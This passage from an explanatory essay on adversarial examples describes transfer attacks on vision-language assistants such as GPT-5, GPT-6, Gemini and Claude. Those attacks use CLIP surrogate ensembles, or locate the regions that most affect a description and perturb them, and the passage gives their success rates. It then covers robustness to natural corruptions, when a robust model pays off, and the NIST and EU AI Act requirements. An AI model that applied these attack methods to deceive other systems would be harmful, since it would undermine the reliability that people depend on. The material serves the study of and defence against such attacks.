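The same attack succeeded on GPT-5 at least 96% of the time, so the GPT-6 models seem harder to fool this way. But the smallest change that would fool them isn't necessarily larger. Outsiders can measure only how well perturbations made with other networks transfer to these models, and a search with access to the weights would probably succeed with smaller changes. Even without that access, adding two other kinds of image network to the four CLIP networks raised the attack's success rates on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points.

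Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, look for the parts of a photograph that most affect an assistant's description of it. They cover one region at a time, record how the description changes, and concentrate the perturbation on the regions that change it most. When they used an open model to find these regions, without querying the target, they succeeded up to 93% of the time against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target raised the highest success rate to 97%. They kept the signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of less than about eight grey levels.

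It is less clear whether longer reasoning makes a model more robust. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had perturbed to fool Google's assistant Bard. The more the model reasoned before choosing a label, the less often the attack succeeded. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared those results with those of smaller vision-language models on the same images, and found that the adversarially trained ones were more robust than o1.

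*Pushing the Frontier* found that reasoning gave little protection. Its attack succeeded 100%, 96% and 99% of the time on GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The reasoning model o3 sometimes flagged part of a picture as glitchy, zoomed in on it, and still described the target. Reasoning can use only what the vision component passes on, so it probably helps more when part of the original scene comes through than when the perturbation has replaced that scene with another. Part of the original scene may have come through in the images made for Bard.

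### Blur, weather and new cameras

The second half of the third premise is that adversarial examples reveal a network's reliance on the wrong evidence, a claim that applies even without an attacker. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues make it hard to call this evidence wrong for photographs from the same source as the training images, because the faint patterns that networks use help to predict the label. The patterns would be a liability if everyday changes, such as fog or a new camera, also disturbed them. In that case, networks that resist attacks should also cope better with those changes.

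Reliability under natural change is a classifier's average accuracy across the conditions in which photographs are likely to be taken, whereas robust accuracy measures how it performs on the worst-case version of each image within a set limit on changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) estimated the average by damaging ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels only about 39% of the damaged photographs correctly, roughly half its score on clean ones.

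Classifiers can lose accuracy even on undamaged images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, so accuracy on the original test set had overstated the networks' reliability even with no attacker involved. The networks stayed in nearly the same order, so the original accuracy was still a good guide to which network was better.

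Adversarial training has mixed effects on natural robustness. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that it made CIFAR-10 networks better at classifying images with noise or blur but worse at classifying those with fog or low contrast. They attribute this to the networks relying less on fine detail, which noise and blur mostly affect, and more on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast affect.

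*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) made the broadest comparison, testing 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial perturbations, carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted performance on those photographs much better. Training on larger and more varied collections helped in several cases, but accuracy remained lower than on the ordinary test set.

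A classifier can be robust to changes in how objects are shown without being robust to small perturbations, and CLIP networks are an example. When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, their best model matched an ordinary ResNet-101 on ImageNet, at 76.2% accuracy. On sketches of the same classes, it scored 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions, it scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. Small perturbations still fool CLIP networks easily, and the attacks on assistants are built on these networks.

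The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation helps predict how well a network handles random noise, but it is a poor predictor for other everyday changes to an image. The "wrong evidence" half of the premise therefore has weak support, and the argument depends mostly on the threat from attackers.

### When a robust model is the better choice

A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images and fewer on attacked ones, so the better choice depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow suggests choosing the network with the highest accuracy on the expected mixture. Let a₁ and b₁ be the standard network's accuracy on clean and attacked images, and a₂ and b₂ those of the robust model. If a share q of the inputs are attacked, the two networks' overall accuracies are

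(1 − q)a₁ + q b₁ and (1 − q)a₂ + q b₂.

The second is larger when q(b₂ − b₁) > (1 − q)(a₁ − a₂), which gives a break-even share of

q = (a₁ − a₂) / ((a₁ − a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)).

A defence's break-even share is the proportion of images that must be attacked for it to match the undefended network's overall accuracy. It equals the accuracy the defence loses on clean images divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy it gains under attack. Kannan and colleagues' 2018 figures for ImageNet give a break-even share of 7.1% for a defence called adversarial logit pairing. A second defence was more accurate than logit pairing on clean images and more accurate than the undefended network under attack, but it was not the best choice at any share of attacked images.

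The table below uses more recent figures. The last row compares CoCa, an ordinary network that reached 91.0% accuracy in 2022, with a robust ImageNet model from 2024 that has about a billion parameters and whose results Zaremba and colleagues cite. The ordinary networks are assumed to get every attacked image wrong, which is close to what attacks achieve on undefended networks.

| Comparison | Clean accuracy, standard and robust | Robust model under attack | Break-even share |
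|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench's ordinary network | 94.78% and 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, best ordinary network | 99.5% and 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, two ResNet-50s | 76.52% and 64.02% | 34.96% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, two very large networks | 91.0% and 83.9% | 71% | 9.1% |

A robust ResNet-50 is more accurate overall than an ordinary one only if more than a quarter of all inputs come from attackers. An application that sorts holiday photographs will never receive that large a share. The threshold is much lower for larger networks. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary and a robust network, is more accurate than RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network on both unmodified and adversarial images, so it is more accurate overall whatever the share of adversarial inputs. Compared with the best ordinary network, it is more accurate overall once that share exceeds 5.8%.

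The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If an error on an attacked image is k times as serious as an ordinary one, b₂ − b₁ must be multiplied by k. With k = 10, the threshold for the two ResNet-50s falls from 26.3% to 3.5%. The share of attacks may also depend on the choice of network, since attackers have more reason to target one that is easy to fool, and this too favours the robust model.

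Other considerations raise the threshold. A better attack can remove most of a model's measured advantage. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye did this to adversarial logit pairing, reducing its accuracy under targeted attack to 0.6%. The formula also assumes that attackers stay within the budget used for testing. Against an attacker who looks for ordinary mistakes, the model with the higher clean accuracy is better, however often attacks occur.

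### What standards and the law require

NIST's 2025 guide, AI 100-2, classifies adversarial examples as evasion, one of the main classes of attack on machine learning. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up best. All three trade some accuracy for robustness and require more computation. According to the guide, building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy is an open problem. The guide provides shared terms and voluntary advice but sets no threshold that a model must meet.

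Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples. This wording is close to Goodfellow's broad definition and doesn't mention small or invisible changes. A provider who tests only against a norm limit has therefore covered only part of what the article describes. The Act deals separately with errors and faults that arise without an attacker. It doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

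The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so it would not cover the traffic-sign readers that Wang and colleagues tested.
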